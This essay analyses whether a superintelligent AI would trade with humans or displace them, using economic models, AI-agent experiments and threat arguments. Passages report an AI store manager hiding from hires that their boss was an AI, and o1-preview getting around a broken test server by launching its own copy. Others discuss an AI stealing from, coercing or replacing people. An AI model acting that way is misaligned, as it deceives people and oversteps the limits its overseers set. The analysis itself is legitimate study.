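An AI that hired people would have to wait for their answers and accept some mistakes. In the delegation condition, both add to *T*, the machine time spent dealing with the human. How much they add depends heavily on how the human's work fits into the AI's other work.

### How long a minute lasts

*Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* describes how Critch explains to people why AI might be dangerous. He shows them a slow-motion film of a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. Then he asks them to imagine AI systems that decide and act 10 million times faster than humans. To these systems, people would be "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects.

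Critch is writing about danger, but the same picture suggests that an AI wouldn't bother to trade with humans. The table shows how long a human's work would seem to take to a faster mind.

| Speed of the AI | One-minute answer | Eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times human speed | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 days |
| 1,000 times | about 17 hours | 11 months |
| 10 million times | 19 years | about 9,100 years |

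The factor of 10 million seems to come from dividing the clock speed of a computer chip, about a billion cycles a second, by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell can fire. Several commenters under Critch's post thought this was far too high for a complete mind. A chip needs many cycles to do anything intelligent, and one commenter noted that good object-recognition software has trouble keeping up with 60 video frames a second. The same commenter found a factor of 100 entirely plausible and thought the argument mostly still held with that figure.

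For an AI running at 1,000 times human speed, waiting a minute for a person to answer a question would be like sending an email at four in the afternoon and getting the reply the next morning. Businesses deal with each other at this pace all the time, because the sender can do other things while waiting.

Thinking faster also doesn't make an AI's machines move faster. Another commenter gave the example of a military drone that has to wait for a human operator's permission to fire. An AI that took over the drone could skip the wait, but the drone would still fly only as fast as its motors allow. Moving it 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. So in physical work such as repairing a roof, a person competes with a machine that may be only somewhat quicker, even though the person is very slow compared with the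 AI's thinking.

### Delay and volume

People's slowness limits both how much work they do in a day and how soon they finish each task. An AI can get more work done in a day by hiring more people. A thousand bricklayers lay about a thousand times as many bricks as one, and a commenter on Critch's post expected that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once while giving each person its full attention. But if someone needs a minute to answer a question, hiring more people won't shorten that minute.

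Suppose an AI needs 50 one-minute answers from geologists about a building site. If the questions are independent, it can ask 50 geologists at once and have all the answers in a minute. If each question depends on the previous answer, the same amount of human work takes at least 50 minutes, which is about 35 days for a mind 1,000 times faster than a human.

A small amount of human work can also account for most of the time a project takes. Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours, and an AI does 99 of those hours' work at 1,000 times human speed, finishing in about six minutes. If a person does the remaining hour, the project takes about 66 minutes, and 91 percent of that time is human work. The project is finished only about 91 times faster than if a person had done all of it.

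The AI loses machine time only if its other work also has to wait for the human. But even if it stays busy, it gets this result late, and a late result is worth less. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, receiving $1 million a day late costs about $270. If AI sped up the economy so much that investments doubled every month, the same delay would cost about $23,000.

An AI could reduce the wait by asking before it needs the answer, or by guessing the answer, carrying on, and discarding the work if the guess is wrong. Guessing correctly nine times in ten would remove nine-tenths of the delay. An AI that predicted people this well would have less need to ask them for information, but it might still need their permission or physical labor. Some projects are slow anyway. Concrete hardens for weeks, so a supervisor who takes an hour to reply during that time does not delay the project.

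Delay could hurt an AI more when it has competitors. A commenter pointed out that AI systems that could work around humans would have an advantage over those that waited for them. If two AIs are racing to claim the same mineral deposit, the one that stops to consult a surveyor may save some machine time but lose the deposit. This argument is strongest where being first brings a lasting benefit. An AI without rivals would have less reason to hurry.

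### One bad step in twenty

Errors can do more harm than delays, because one person's mistake may ruin work that others did well. Kremer (1993) built an economic model around this possibility in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components.

In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after the worker has done one task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or someone who always takes 5 percent off its value. Leaving out capital, which Kremer includes, the expected value of the product is

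*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *V* is its value if nobody makes a mistake. The skills are multiplied together, so a weakness in one task reduces what all the others are worth.

Suppose an AI makes something in 20 steps and gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time. All 20 succeed with probability 0.999²⁰, or 98.0 percent. If a human who succeeds 95 percent of the time does one of the steps, the probability falls to 0.999¹⁹ × 0.95, or 93.2 percent. Handing over the step costs the AI about 4.8 percent of the product's value, so the trade is worthwhile only if the human saves the AI more than that.

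This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the product is worth $1 million and the AI spends $600,000 on machine time to make it, divided equally among 20 steps. Doing one step costs the AI $30,000, while letting the human do it costs $48,000 in expected failures. Even a human who worked for free and needed no explanation would leave the AI $18,000 worse off. Kremer mentions this possibility for a bricklayer whose skill doesn't match that of the other builders, writing that the wage a firm could afford to offer him "might even be negative."

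The human's mistakes also cost more when the other workers are better. In a team of 20 humans with a *q* of 0.95, the product succeeds 36 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with the AI raises the product's expected value by 1.8 percent of *V*, while replacing the last human in a team of AIs raises it by 4.8 percent. Kremer's model therefore predicts that firms will match workers of similar skill. By the same logic, a very reliable AI has a reason to keep unreliable people out of its production.

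Kremer's model assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes an extension by the economist Garett Jones, who adds a "foolproof" sector where mistakes matter much less. If an AI buys 100 poems and five are bad, it has lost only those five. Kremer's argument is therefore much stronger against employing people inside an AI's projects than against buying finished goods from them. Buying finished goods is also the kind of trade that takes the least explaining.

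### What a check is worth

The human's 5 percent error rate costs so much in the example because nobody notices the mistake until the product fails. The table shows what happens to the $1 million product if the AI can catch and repair some of the mistakes beforehand.

| Who does the human's step | Chance that the product works | Expected loss from failures, compared with the AI doing it |
|---|---|---|
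| The AI | 98.0% | – |
| One human, unchecked | 93.2% | $48,000 |
| One human, with a check that catches nine mistakes in ten | 97.6% | $3,900 |
| Three humans, with the AI using the majority's answer | 97.4% | $6,100 |

With the check, the AI saves $30,000 worth of its own work and loses $3,900 to failures, which leaves $26,100 to cover the explanation, the check, the repairs and the human's pay. If the check costs $1,000, plenty is left for a deal. But if checking takes more than 87 percent of the machine time needed to do the step, the AI loses money even if the human works for free.

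The effort needed to check work, compared with doing it, varies enormously from task to task. Finding a lost dog may take someone two days, but the owner can confirm in a second that it is the right dog. The obvious way to check a count of the seabirds on a cliff is to count them again, and an AI that has to do this gains nothing from the human's number. Plenty of skilled work lies between these extremes. Anyone can see whether a repaired roof keeps out the rain, but finding a hidden flaw in a weld may take special equipment.

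An AI can check human work without knowing the answer by asking three people and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. If each person is wrong 5 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two are wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. The AI pays three wages, but comparing the answers takes hardly any machine time. The method doesn't work when people tend to make the same mistake, or for tasks that can be done only once, such as an operation on a patient.

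An AI could also give the human the step where a mistake does the least harm. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was acceptable. A mistake in preparing the canvas wasted little work, but a mistake near the end could waste all of it. In the $1 million example, a human who ruins the first of the 20 steps costs the AI about $30,000 if the AI notices at once and starts again. A human who ruins the last step costs it the $600,000 it has spent. If the human makes one mistake in 20 attempts, the average loss per attempt is $1,500 at the first step and $30,000 at the last.

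The human may also get stuck, which is easier to notice than a mistake but also takes up the AI's time. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models a worker who solves a share *z* of the problems they meet and takes the rest to a more knowledgeable helper, which may be an AI. Each request uses *h* units of the helper's time, compared with one unit for attempting a problem from the beginning. A worker who solves 60 percent of the problems and needs half a unit of help with each of the others uses an average of 0.2 units of the AI's time per problem, so the AI can deal with five times as many problems as it could alone. Garicano says that workers are paid for the computing time they save.

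His model assumes that *h* is less than one, so helping with a problem always takes less time than solving it. People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans dispute this assumption. If helping took three units because the AI had to work out what the human had misunderstood, the same worker would take up 1.2 units of the AI's time per problem, and the AI would be better off alone. In general, the worker saves the AI time only if *h* × (1 − *z*) is less than one. A person who solves 95 percent of the problems unaided would still save the AI time at *h* = 3, and at any *h* below 20. Communication barriers therefore matter least for people with a long record of solving problems alone.

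### People and AI on the same job

Experiments on combining people with AI offer some support for Kremer's worry. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose in decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, and did better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a human usually made the result worse when the AI alone outperformed the humans, but the combination usually beat both when the humans were better to begin with.

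The AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are now mostly out of date. The averages are less interesting than the pattern, which is that many participants could overrule a better decision-maker but apparently didn't know when to do so. The experiments measured performance but not the value of each side's time, and an AI might accept a slightly worse result if the human saved it enough machine time.

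More recent evidence shows that humans add a good deal to the work of much stronger systems. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The company was reporting on its own systems, and a brief hint presumably counts the same as extensive help.

Some companies are trying to sell this kind of help directly to the AI. Humwork, a start-up announced on Y Combinator, says it connects a stuck AI agent to a human expert in under 30 seconds. For an AI 1,000 times faster than a person, a 30-second wait would be equivalent to more than eight hours. The company, which has a commercial interest in saying so, claims that agents often get 80 percent of the way through a job and then keep failing at the same problem. Its service reverses the usual roles in Garicano's model, with the AI as the worker and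 the human as the expert it asks for help.

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model called CheXNet was beating radiologists on some tests. Yet Garicano notes that demand and pay for radiologists have never been higher. He thinks the variety of real cases and the question of who is liable for a mistake keep a human in each job. Liability protects human work only where someone can hold the AI's user responsible, and it isn't clear that anyone could hold a superintelligence responsible.

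### AI agents that hire people

By 2026, a few AI agents were hiring people themselves, mostly because the agents had no bodies. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people for physical tasks, opened in early February. On 20 February it advertised 539,000 registered workers, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 active listings, about one for every 1,800 workers, though some listings were for several workers.

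*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes how a reporter tried the site and earned nothing. One of his jobs was to deliver flowers, which turned out to be an advertisement for an AI company. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, he ignored a message about the job one evening, and by the next day the agent had sent him ten more. Some were only 30 minutes apart, and all asked whether he had delivered the flowers. The agent could send reminders with almost no effort, but they made the job less attractive to him.

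Much of the text in the site's listings is about checking the work. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, had coders read 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and record what evidence workers had to supply. Seventy-one percent of the listings required more than one kind of evidence. Thirty-seven percent required photographs, 31 percent proof of identity and 27 percent video, while 19 percent required work or evidence on several separate occasions. A photograph lets a buyer check that a bouquet was delivered with little effort, partly because the worker has to document the delivery and give up some privacy to do it.

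Most of these buyers seem to have been people. Only 72 of the 779 listings labeled the buyer as an agent or bot, and nobody had verified the labels. Those listings asked for physical work more often than the ones with a human label (75 percent against 45 percent), as one would expect, since software can't do that work itself. They also asked for repeated checks more often, but that difference reversed when YeckehZaare removed a single name that accounted for many of the listings. The study covers what buyers asked for, so it can't show whether anybody did the work or was paid.

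Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put an agent in charge of employees. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude and opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell them at first that their boss would be an AI. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call one of them in at the last minute.

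One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it only gave the employee warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up the policy. According to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and chose dismissal only after a company staff member asked whether the employee was really the right fit. The company's head admitted that this was a leading question. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

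By then, the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, a loss that Time magazine attributed partly to Luna's leniency. In this case an unreliable worker did cost the AI's business something. Checking whether the worker was late was trivial, since it takes only a clock, but Luna failed to remember what to do about it.

At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the human staff caught the AI agent's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

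The journalist Evan Ratliff did no better in a similar attempt, in which his AI agents ran a small company. The agents interviewed applicants and supervised a human intern, and Ratliff told Scientific American it was fair to say this "went poorly."

These are only a few cases, and several became news because something went wrong. Andon Labs employs and pays the shop's workers, handled the lease, and steps in when it sees fit, so Luna is closer to a manager than a trading partner. Even so, the cases make it fairly clear why present systems need people. The AI made the mistakes that caused the most trouble, and humans notice when an instruction makes no sense. They can also carry boxes and talk to a customer at the counter.

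A superintelligence would presumably remember its handbook and know about eggs. It would then find people easier to manage than Luna does, but it would also have less use for their corrections. Suppose a human reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes on projects worth $1 million each. The reviewer is worth $50,000 per project if the AI would otherwise ruin one in ten, but only $500 if it would ruin one in a thousand, minus the cost of any machine time the AI spends answering the reviewer's questions. For physical work, an AI needs people or robots however good its judgement is, so people's value depends on how their pay and upkeep compare with the cost of a robot.

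## Keeping promises and enforcing deals

An AI that hired people would have to expect a few saboteurs as well as honest mistakes. The saboteurs could do more harm, because they can choose when and where to do the most damage. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that people would meet Yudkowsky's condition on keeping bargains estimated that 0.1 to 20 percent would turn to sabotage if an AI told people to leave their land or die.

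Another participant in the same discussion argued more broadly that defending against an intelligent enemy is very expensive, so hiring someone with even a 1 percent chance of actively trying to harm you is probably a bad move. This participant thought people could be useless to an AI as trading partners if one in a hundred decided to smash the robots.

### One saboteur in a hundred

Suppose an AI hires 100 people for a day. For 99 of them, the work is worth $100 more to the AI than it spends on pay, explanations and checking. The other is a saboteur. The honest workers together produce a net gain of $9,900, so the group is worth hiring only if the saboteur does less than $9,900 of damage.

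If a share *s* of workers are saboteurs and each honest worker brings a gain of *g*, the AI can tolerate damage of up to *g*(1 − *s*)/*s* per saboteur. With *g* at $100, the commenter's guess covers a wide range:

| Share of saboteurs | Damage per saboteur at which hiring stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $99,900 |
| 1% | $9,900 |
| 5% | $1,900 |
| 20% | $400 |

The damage one worker can do depends on the job. A hostile apple picker might ruin a few trees, but a hostile data centre technician could wreck equipment worth millions. The claim about a 1 percent risk is therefore convincing for the technician but wrong for the apple picker, since employers routinely hire staff knowing that a few will steal.

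The AI should also count only the damage that hiring people makes possible. Someone who hates the AI can cut a power line without working for it, so refusing to hire people doesn't remove that danger. Refusing might even increase the danger, since people who earn nothing from the AI have less to lose by attacking it.

The share of saboteurs also depends on the offer, and the commenter's guess was about a deadly threat. Suppose one worker in a hundred is a saboteur who does $9,900 of damage, so that the AI only breaks even. If paying everyone $10 more halves the number of saboteurs, the AI gains about $40 per worker. The possibility of sabotage therefore gives people a little bargaining power, although an AI could also respond by watching everyone more closely or hiring only the most obedient. The commenter thought the most diligent, compliant or fearful 1 percent of people might make good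 trading partners, but still called that a catastrophic outcome.

### Ways to limit the damage

An AI could copy several methods that employers use to deal with people they can't fully trust. Each would add to *T*, the machine time spent dealing with people, or to *P*, the cost of paying them.

The simplest safeguard is to limit what a worker can reach. Suppose a saboteur with access to a whole building site could do $50,000 of damage, and one worker in a hundred is a saboteur. The expected loss is $500 per worker, far more than the $99 the AI gains on average from the work. If locked doors and a narrower job keep the damage to $5,000, the expected loss falls to $50, and the AI gains $49 overall. The restrictions are worthwhile if they cost less than $49 per worker, including the value of the work they prevent, such as repairing a leak in a control room the plumber can't enter.

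Payment on delivery protects the AI from people who would take the money and disappear. It does little against a saboteur, who isn't motivated by the pay. It also moves the risk to the worker, who has to do the job before finding out whether the AI will pay. A worker who would do a job for a guaranteed $90, but thinks there is a 10% chance of not being paid, will ask for at least $100.

Insurance spreads losses without reducing them. An insurer that covers $5,000 of damage by one worker in a hundred has to charge more than $50 per worker to stay in business. An AI with a million workers could avoid paying the insurer's margin by covering its own losses, which would be fairly predictable. It could expect about 10,000 saboteurs to cause $50 million of damage, against gains of $99 million. Insurance would be more useful if the insurer investigated workers itself, using cheap human time instead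 of machine time. But no human insurer could repeatedly pay for the loss of a large data centre.

The AI could also buy from firms instead of individuals. A firm checks and supervises its own staff, and it may lose all its business if one of them does serious harm. Suppose a firm's checks reduce the share of saboteurs from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Even with the full $50,000 at risk, the AI would gain about $50 per worker before the firm's fee, or about $20 after a fee of $30.

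These calculations assume that saboteurs act alone. If a whole firm or town turned against the AI together, checking each person's past would not have predicted it, and the losses would all come at once. Police and courts would help with individual offenders, and people already pay for them. An AI that wanted to keep trading would have some reason to leave those institutions in place.

### Losing a bargain without noticing

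People dealing with a superintelligence would have the opposite problem, because they might not be able to tell whether it had kept its side of the deal, or even whether the deal was good. Nobody can test this directly, but in some experiments stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

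The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed. They later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

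| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item sold for $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost its owner about 12 or 13 percent of the price. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up for their disadvantage that way.

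Most participants who got worse deals seem not to have noticed. Participants ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. However, the sample was small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, and the deals made in the mixed markets were never carried out.

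No agent in this experiment broke a promise to deliver or pay. The people with Haiku agents got worse terms, which is different from being cheated. But someone who can't tell that $38 is a poor price for a bike would probably find it even harder to judge whether a superintelligence had kept a complicated agreement.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older language models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The researchers compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, which served as the strong model, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Weaker sellers received 7 to 14 percent less, while weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2 percent more.

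A 14 percent lower price can reduce a seller's profit by much more than 14 percent. If a shop pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100, its profit falls 70 percent, from $20 to $6. However, the 14 percent figure comes from 39 products with an average payment of over $1.4 million, so it probably depends mostly on a few expensive properties.

Some weak models also accepted deals they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, going over its budget in 11.8 percent of cases as a buyer and below the wholesale cost in 7.9 percent as a seller. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7 and 0.5 percent. Several models with generous budgets paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary.

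These mistakes undermine the assumption in the theory of comparative advantage that both sides gain from a trade because neither accepts terms worse than its outside option. A party can reliably refuse such terms only if it knows what its outside option is worth. A person usually knows how much an hour of their time is worth to them and can turn down a bad wage, but someone selling the mineral rights under a town may have no idea what those rights are worth. A superintelligence could probably also work out the lowest price a person would accept, much as the sellers learned what buyers could pay when the buyers revealed their budgets.

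Zhu and colleagues had no human users in their simulations, so they couldn't ask whether people noticed when they got a worse deal. Both experiments also involve much smaller differences in ability than the one between a person and a superintelligence. They show that a modest difference is enough to change the price, but they don't show how much worse the terms would get if the difference were much larger.

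### Deals that fear prevents

People who expect to be cheated and can't detect it may refuse deals that would have been good for them. Suppose an AI wants to use a farmer's hillside for ten years, which would cost the farmer $60,000. In return, the AI offers a new treatment for the farmer's cattle that is worth $100,000 if it works as promised and nothing if it doesn't. The farmer can't tell beforehand whether it will work.

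The farmer should accept only if the chance that the AI is honest is more than 60 percent. At 50 percent the farmer refuses, and if the AI was honest, the farmer misses a gain of $40,000 and the AI does not get the hillside. Offering a treatment worth $130,000 instead would give the farmer no new reason to trust the AI, because a dishonest AI can promise $130,000 as easily as $100,000. The larger promise may also look suspicious.

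The AI could offer something the farmer can check, such as grain, and hand it over before taking the hillside. This might take more machine time. If the AI needs two seconds to produce the treatment and eight to produce grain of the same value, the farmer's inability to check the treatment adds six seconds. An AI that needed the hillside badly would accept the extra time, but one that would gain only five seconds from the original deal would go elsewhere.

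Another AI could check the offer for the farmer, just as the agents in Anthropic's market bargained for their owners. It would have to be capable enough to spot a trick and loyal enough to report it. The experiments suggest that a weaker adviser would miss some of what the stronger side was doing, and that the farmer might not notice that the adviser had missed anything.

Reputation can sometimes replace checking by an outside authority. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites research on people who cooperated without a state to enforce their agreements, including medieval Maghribi traders and diamond dealers. A trader who cheats one member of such a group can lose the business of all the others. For this threat to restrain a superintelligence, people would have to discover its cheating, tell one another, and still have something it wanted to buy.

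### Payment in advance

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, also describes a case in which humans need neither a court nor a reputation system. In his model, a superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare, is too strong for anyone to punish, and deals with humans only once. He adapts the model from economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

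The AI wants zinc, and the humans move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, because stealing is cheaper than paying. If they produce only enough for their own use, there is little to steal, and the AI has three options:

- It can steal what little there is.
- It can ignore the humans and spend its resources on something else.
- It can pay in advance for zinc that the humans promise to produce later.

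Thompson assumes that trade is worth more to the AI than ignoring the humans, and that ignoring them is worth more than stealing almost nothing. Let *E* be the value of trade to the AI and *I* the value of ignoring the humans. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies *E* by a discount factor *β*, a number between zero and one that is higher for a more patient AI. It pays in advance if *βE* is at least *I*, or

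*β* ≥ *I*/*E*.

Suppose trade is worth 10 to the AI, ignoring the humans is worth 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trade later is then worth 9 to the AI now, more than the 8 it would get from ignoring the humans, so the AI pays them. The humans get the payment before they do the work, so they don't have to trust the AI at all.

The model contains no transaction costs. If finding the miners, explaining the order and checking the zinc costs the AI 1.5 up front, trade is worth only 7.5, and the AI ignores the humans. With these numbers, the AI will accept a cost of at most 1. To accept a cost of 1.5, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.95. The humans could also make the deal worthwhile for the AI by asking for a slightly smaller payment, if they could afford to.

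Even a transaction cost of 1 may be too much, because Thompson discounts the whole value of the trade although the AI pays at the start. Suppose the trade is worth 10 because the AI pays 5 for zinc worth 15. Receiving the zinc later is worth 13.5 now, so the trade is worth 8.5 instead of 9. The AI could then bear a transaction cost of only 0.5.

### Would both sides keep to the credit deal?

If the AI pays in advance, the humans no longer fear being cheated, but the AI risks that they will take the payment and produce nothing. In the model, the AI responds to a default by seizing what it can of the humans' few possessions. Since they gain nothing else by defaulting, they always deliver.

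Thompson's payoffs leave out the effort that the humans would save by defaulting. Suppose that if the humans defaulted, the AI could seize goods worth 1.8 to them after discounting, while producing the zinc would take effort worth 3 to them. They would gain 1.2 by breaking their promise. An AI that foresaw this would not pay, and the trade would never start. The humans in the model are safe from theft because they own so little, but this also gives them less to lose by defaulting.

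The AI could threaten a harsher punishment or pay in instalments. With ten instalments, it would risk only a tenth of the payment each time, but it would have to make ten checks and ten payments. If each round cost 0.1, the ten rounds would use up the whole margin of 1 in Thompson's version of the example.

The model also treats humanity as a single player. This simplification matters less for withholding production, because nobody wants to dig zinc for an AI to steal, whatever other people do. It matters more for keeping the promise to deliver. If the AI pays a million miners and some default, it has to find out which ones or punish honest miners too, and miners who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to deliver.

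Thompson suggests that an AI could have only one chance to deal with humans if many powerful AIs each had a weak claim to what humans own. But once the humans had dug the zinc they owed, another AI could also steal it before the buyer collected it. The buyer would have to guard the mine or accept the risk. If the chance of theft were one in five, the average value of a trade worth 9 would fall to 7.2, and the buyer would again do better to ignore the humans.

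The AI in this model can't force people to work, although an AI too strong for anyone to punish could presumably threaten them. Thompson discusses enslavement only for an AI with a lasting stake in human output. Nobody can steal zinc that humans haven't yet produced, but a threat can make them produce it. Guards and unwilling workers are expensive, but withholding work protects people only if forcing them costs the AI more than paying them.

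Thompson concludes that a "somewhat patient" AI is enough for trade, and he expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects to exist for a million years may prefer resources now if it can make them grow. In the example without transaction costs, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8. If the AI's other investments earn 10 percent a year, it can wait more than two years for the zinc. If they double every month, it will pay in advance only for zinc that arrives within about ten days.

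The patience the AI needs also depends on what else it could do with its resources. If ignoring the humans were worth 9.5 instead of 8, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would not pay them in advance, even with no transaction costs.

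## When replacing or displacing humans is cheaper than paying them

Thompson's superintelligence could steal from people, ignore them or pay them, but it had no machine that dug zinc more cheaply than they did. Many people who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans expect it to have such machines. They consider transaction costs a side issue because, even if the AI could explain everything instantly to perfectly honest people, it would still have a better use for the land and energy those people live on.

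This argument already appeared in the 2010 LessWrong thread about transaction costs, where Nesov pointed out that comparative advantage explains why trading with an inefficient partner is better than ignoring it. If the AI can convert the partner into something else, it has to compare trading with converting, and converting is better for the AI when it takes few resources and the result is much more efficient. Nesov thought it reasonable to leave this option out for now, because present-day society mostly lacks it.

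In the hamburger example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the energy the human uses for one cat video would let the AI make 500. Taking that energy would therefore be worth far more to the AI than any trade, even with no transaction costs.

Some writers on AI risk have suggested that the AI could eliminate people and still trade, by creating better trading partners to replace them. People do something similar when they clear a forest, along with the animals in it, to make room for houses.

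Yudkowsky thinks some technology could do anything a human does with fewer resources, and he has illustrated this with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines use people as a source of electricity. The machines could talk to people and pay them to pedal generator bikes, and some people would pedal reliably, but this would be a poor way to make electricity. Someone who pedals for eight hours at 100 watts generates 0.8 kilowatt-hours and uses about 3.2 kilowatt-hours of food energy, because muscles turn roughly a quarter of that energy into motion. A power station that burned the same food at 40 percent efficiency would generate about 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

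Electricity is an easy case for Yudkowsky because people are so bad at generating it. They are better at thinking, which a human brain does on about 20 watts, far less than a single high-end data centre chip uses today. The claim that technology will beat people at everything, even after counting all the resources it uses, is a prediction, though there is no obvious reason why brains should be the most efficient thinking machines possible.

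### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky argues the point at more length in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which answers people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson shell. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that share of its energy if it left a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but doesn't give away $77, the same share of his wealth, just because someone asks.

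Suppose the AI could make $77 worth of goods with Earth's sunlight, but could gain at most $5 by leaving the light to people and trading with them. Trading would be better for the AI than ignoring people, but taking the light would gain it $72 more. To buy the sunlight with what they make from it, people would have to produce goods worth more than $77 to the AI, and comparative advantage doesn't imply that they can.

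Keeping everyone alive would take much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. As a share of the Sun's output, that is equivalent to less than a twentieth of a cent of Arnault's fortune, or about 36 cents if producing the food wasted 99.9 percent of the energy. People who agreed to live in compact habitats would therefore need to trade for far less energy. Yudkowsky's own point is that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive without a large solar system. An AI that didn't care would still need something in return for supplying the energy.

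The essay also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky gives several reasons. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods and lived contentedly on a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model was assigned to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found another way in, started a new copy of the server and made it print the answer. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

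The argument about companies is convincing as long as they can keep building new systems. The security test is weaker evidence, because persisting at an assigned task is different from wanting unlimited resources.

### What happened to horses

Yudkowsky's other example is horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived. He writes that it isn't always profitable to pay horses enough hay to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same observation about Britain, where the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

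Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has studied how people used horses over nearly 6,000 years. For most of that time, better technology increased the demand for them. Railways replaced horses on long routes, but the economy grew so much that short trips created more work for horses than the railways had taken away. Some people feared that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete, but technology did so only much later. By about 1920, machines could do almost everything a horse could do, and the number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States then fell from over 25 million to about 3 million by 1970.

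Lowenstein attributes this decline to the opportunity cost of land. People still keep many horses as pets, but they aren't fond enough of them to go on growing feed for 25 million. Transaction costs don't explain the decline, since horses were no harder to steer in 1920 than in 1820.

In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the LessWrong writer Sherrinford argues that horses are not a counterexample to Ricardo's theory because it never applied to them. The theory compares trade with self-sufficiency, so it assumes that each party owns itself and can decline to trade. Horses never agreed to work for people and couldn't opt out.

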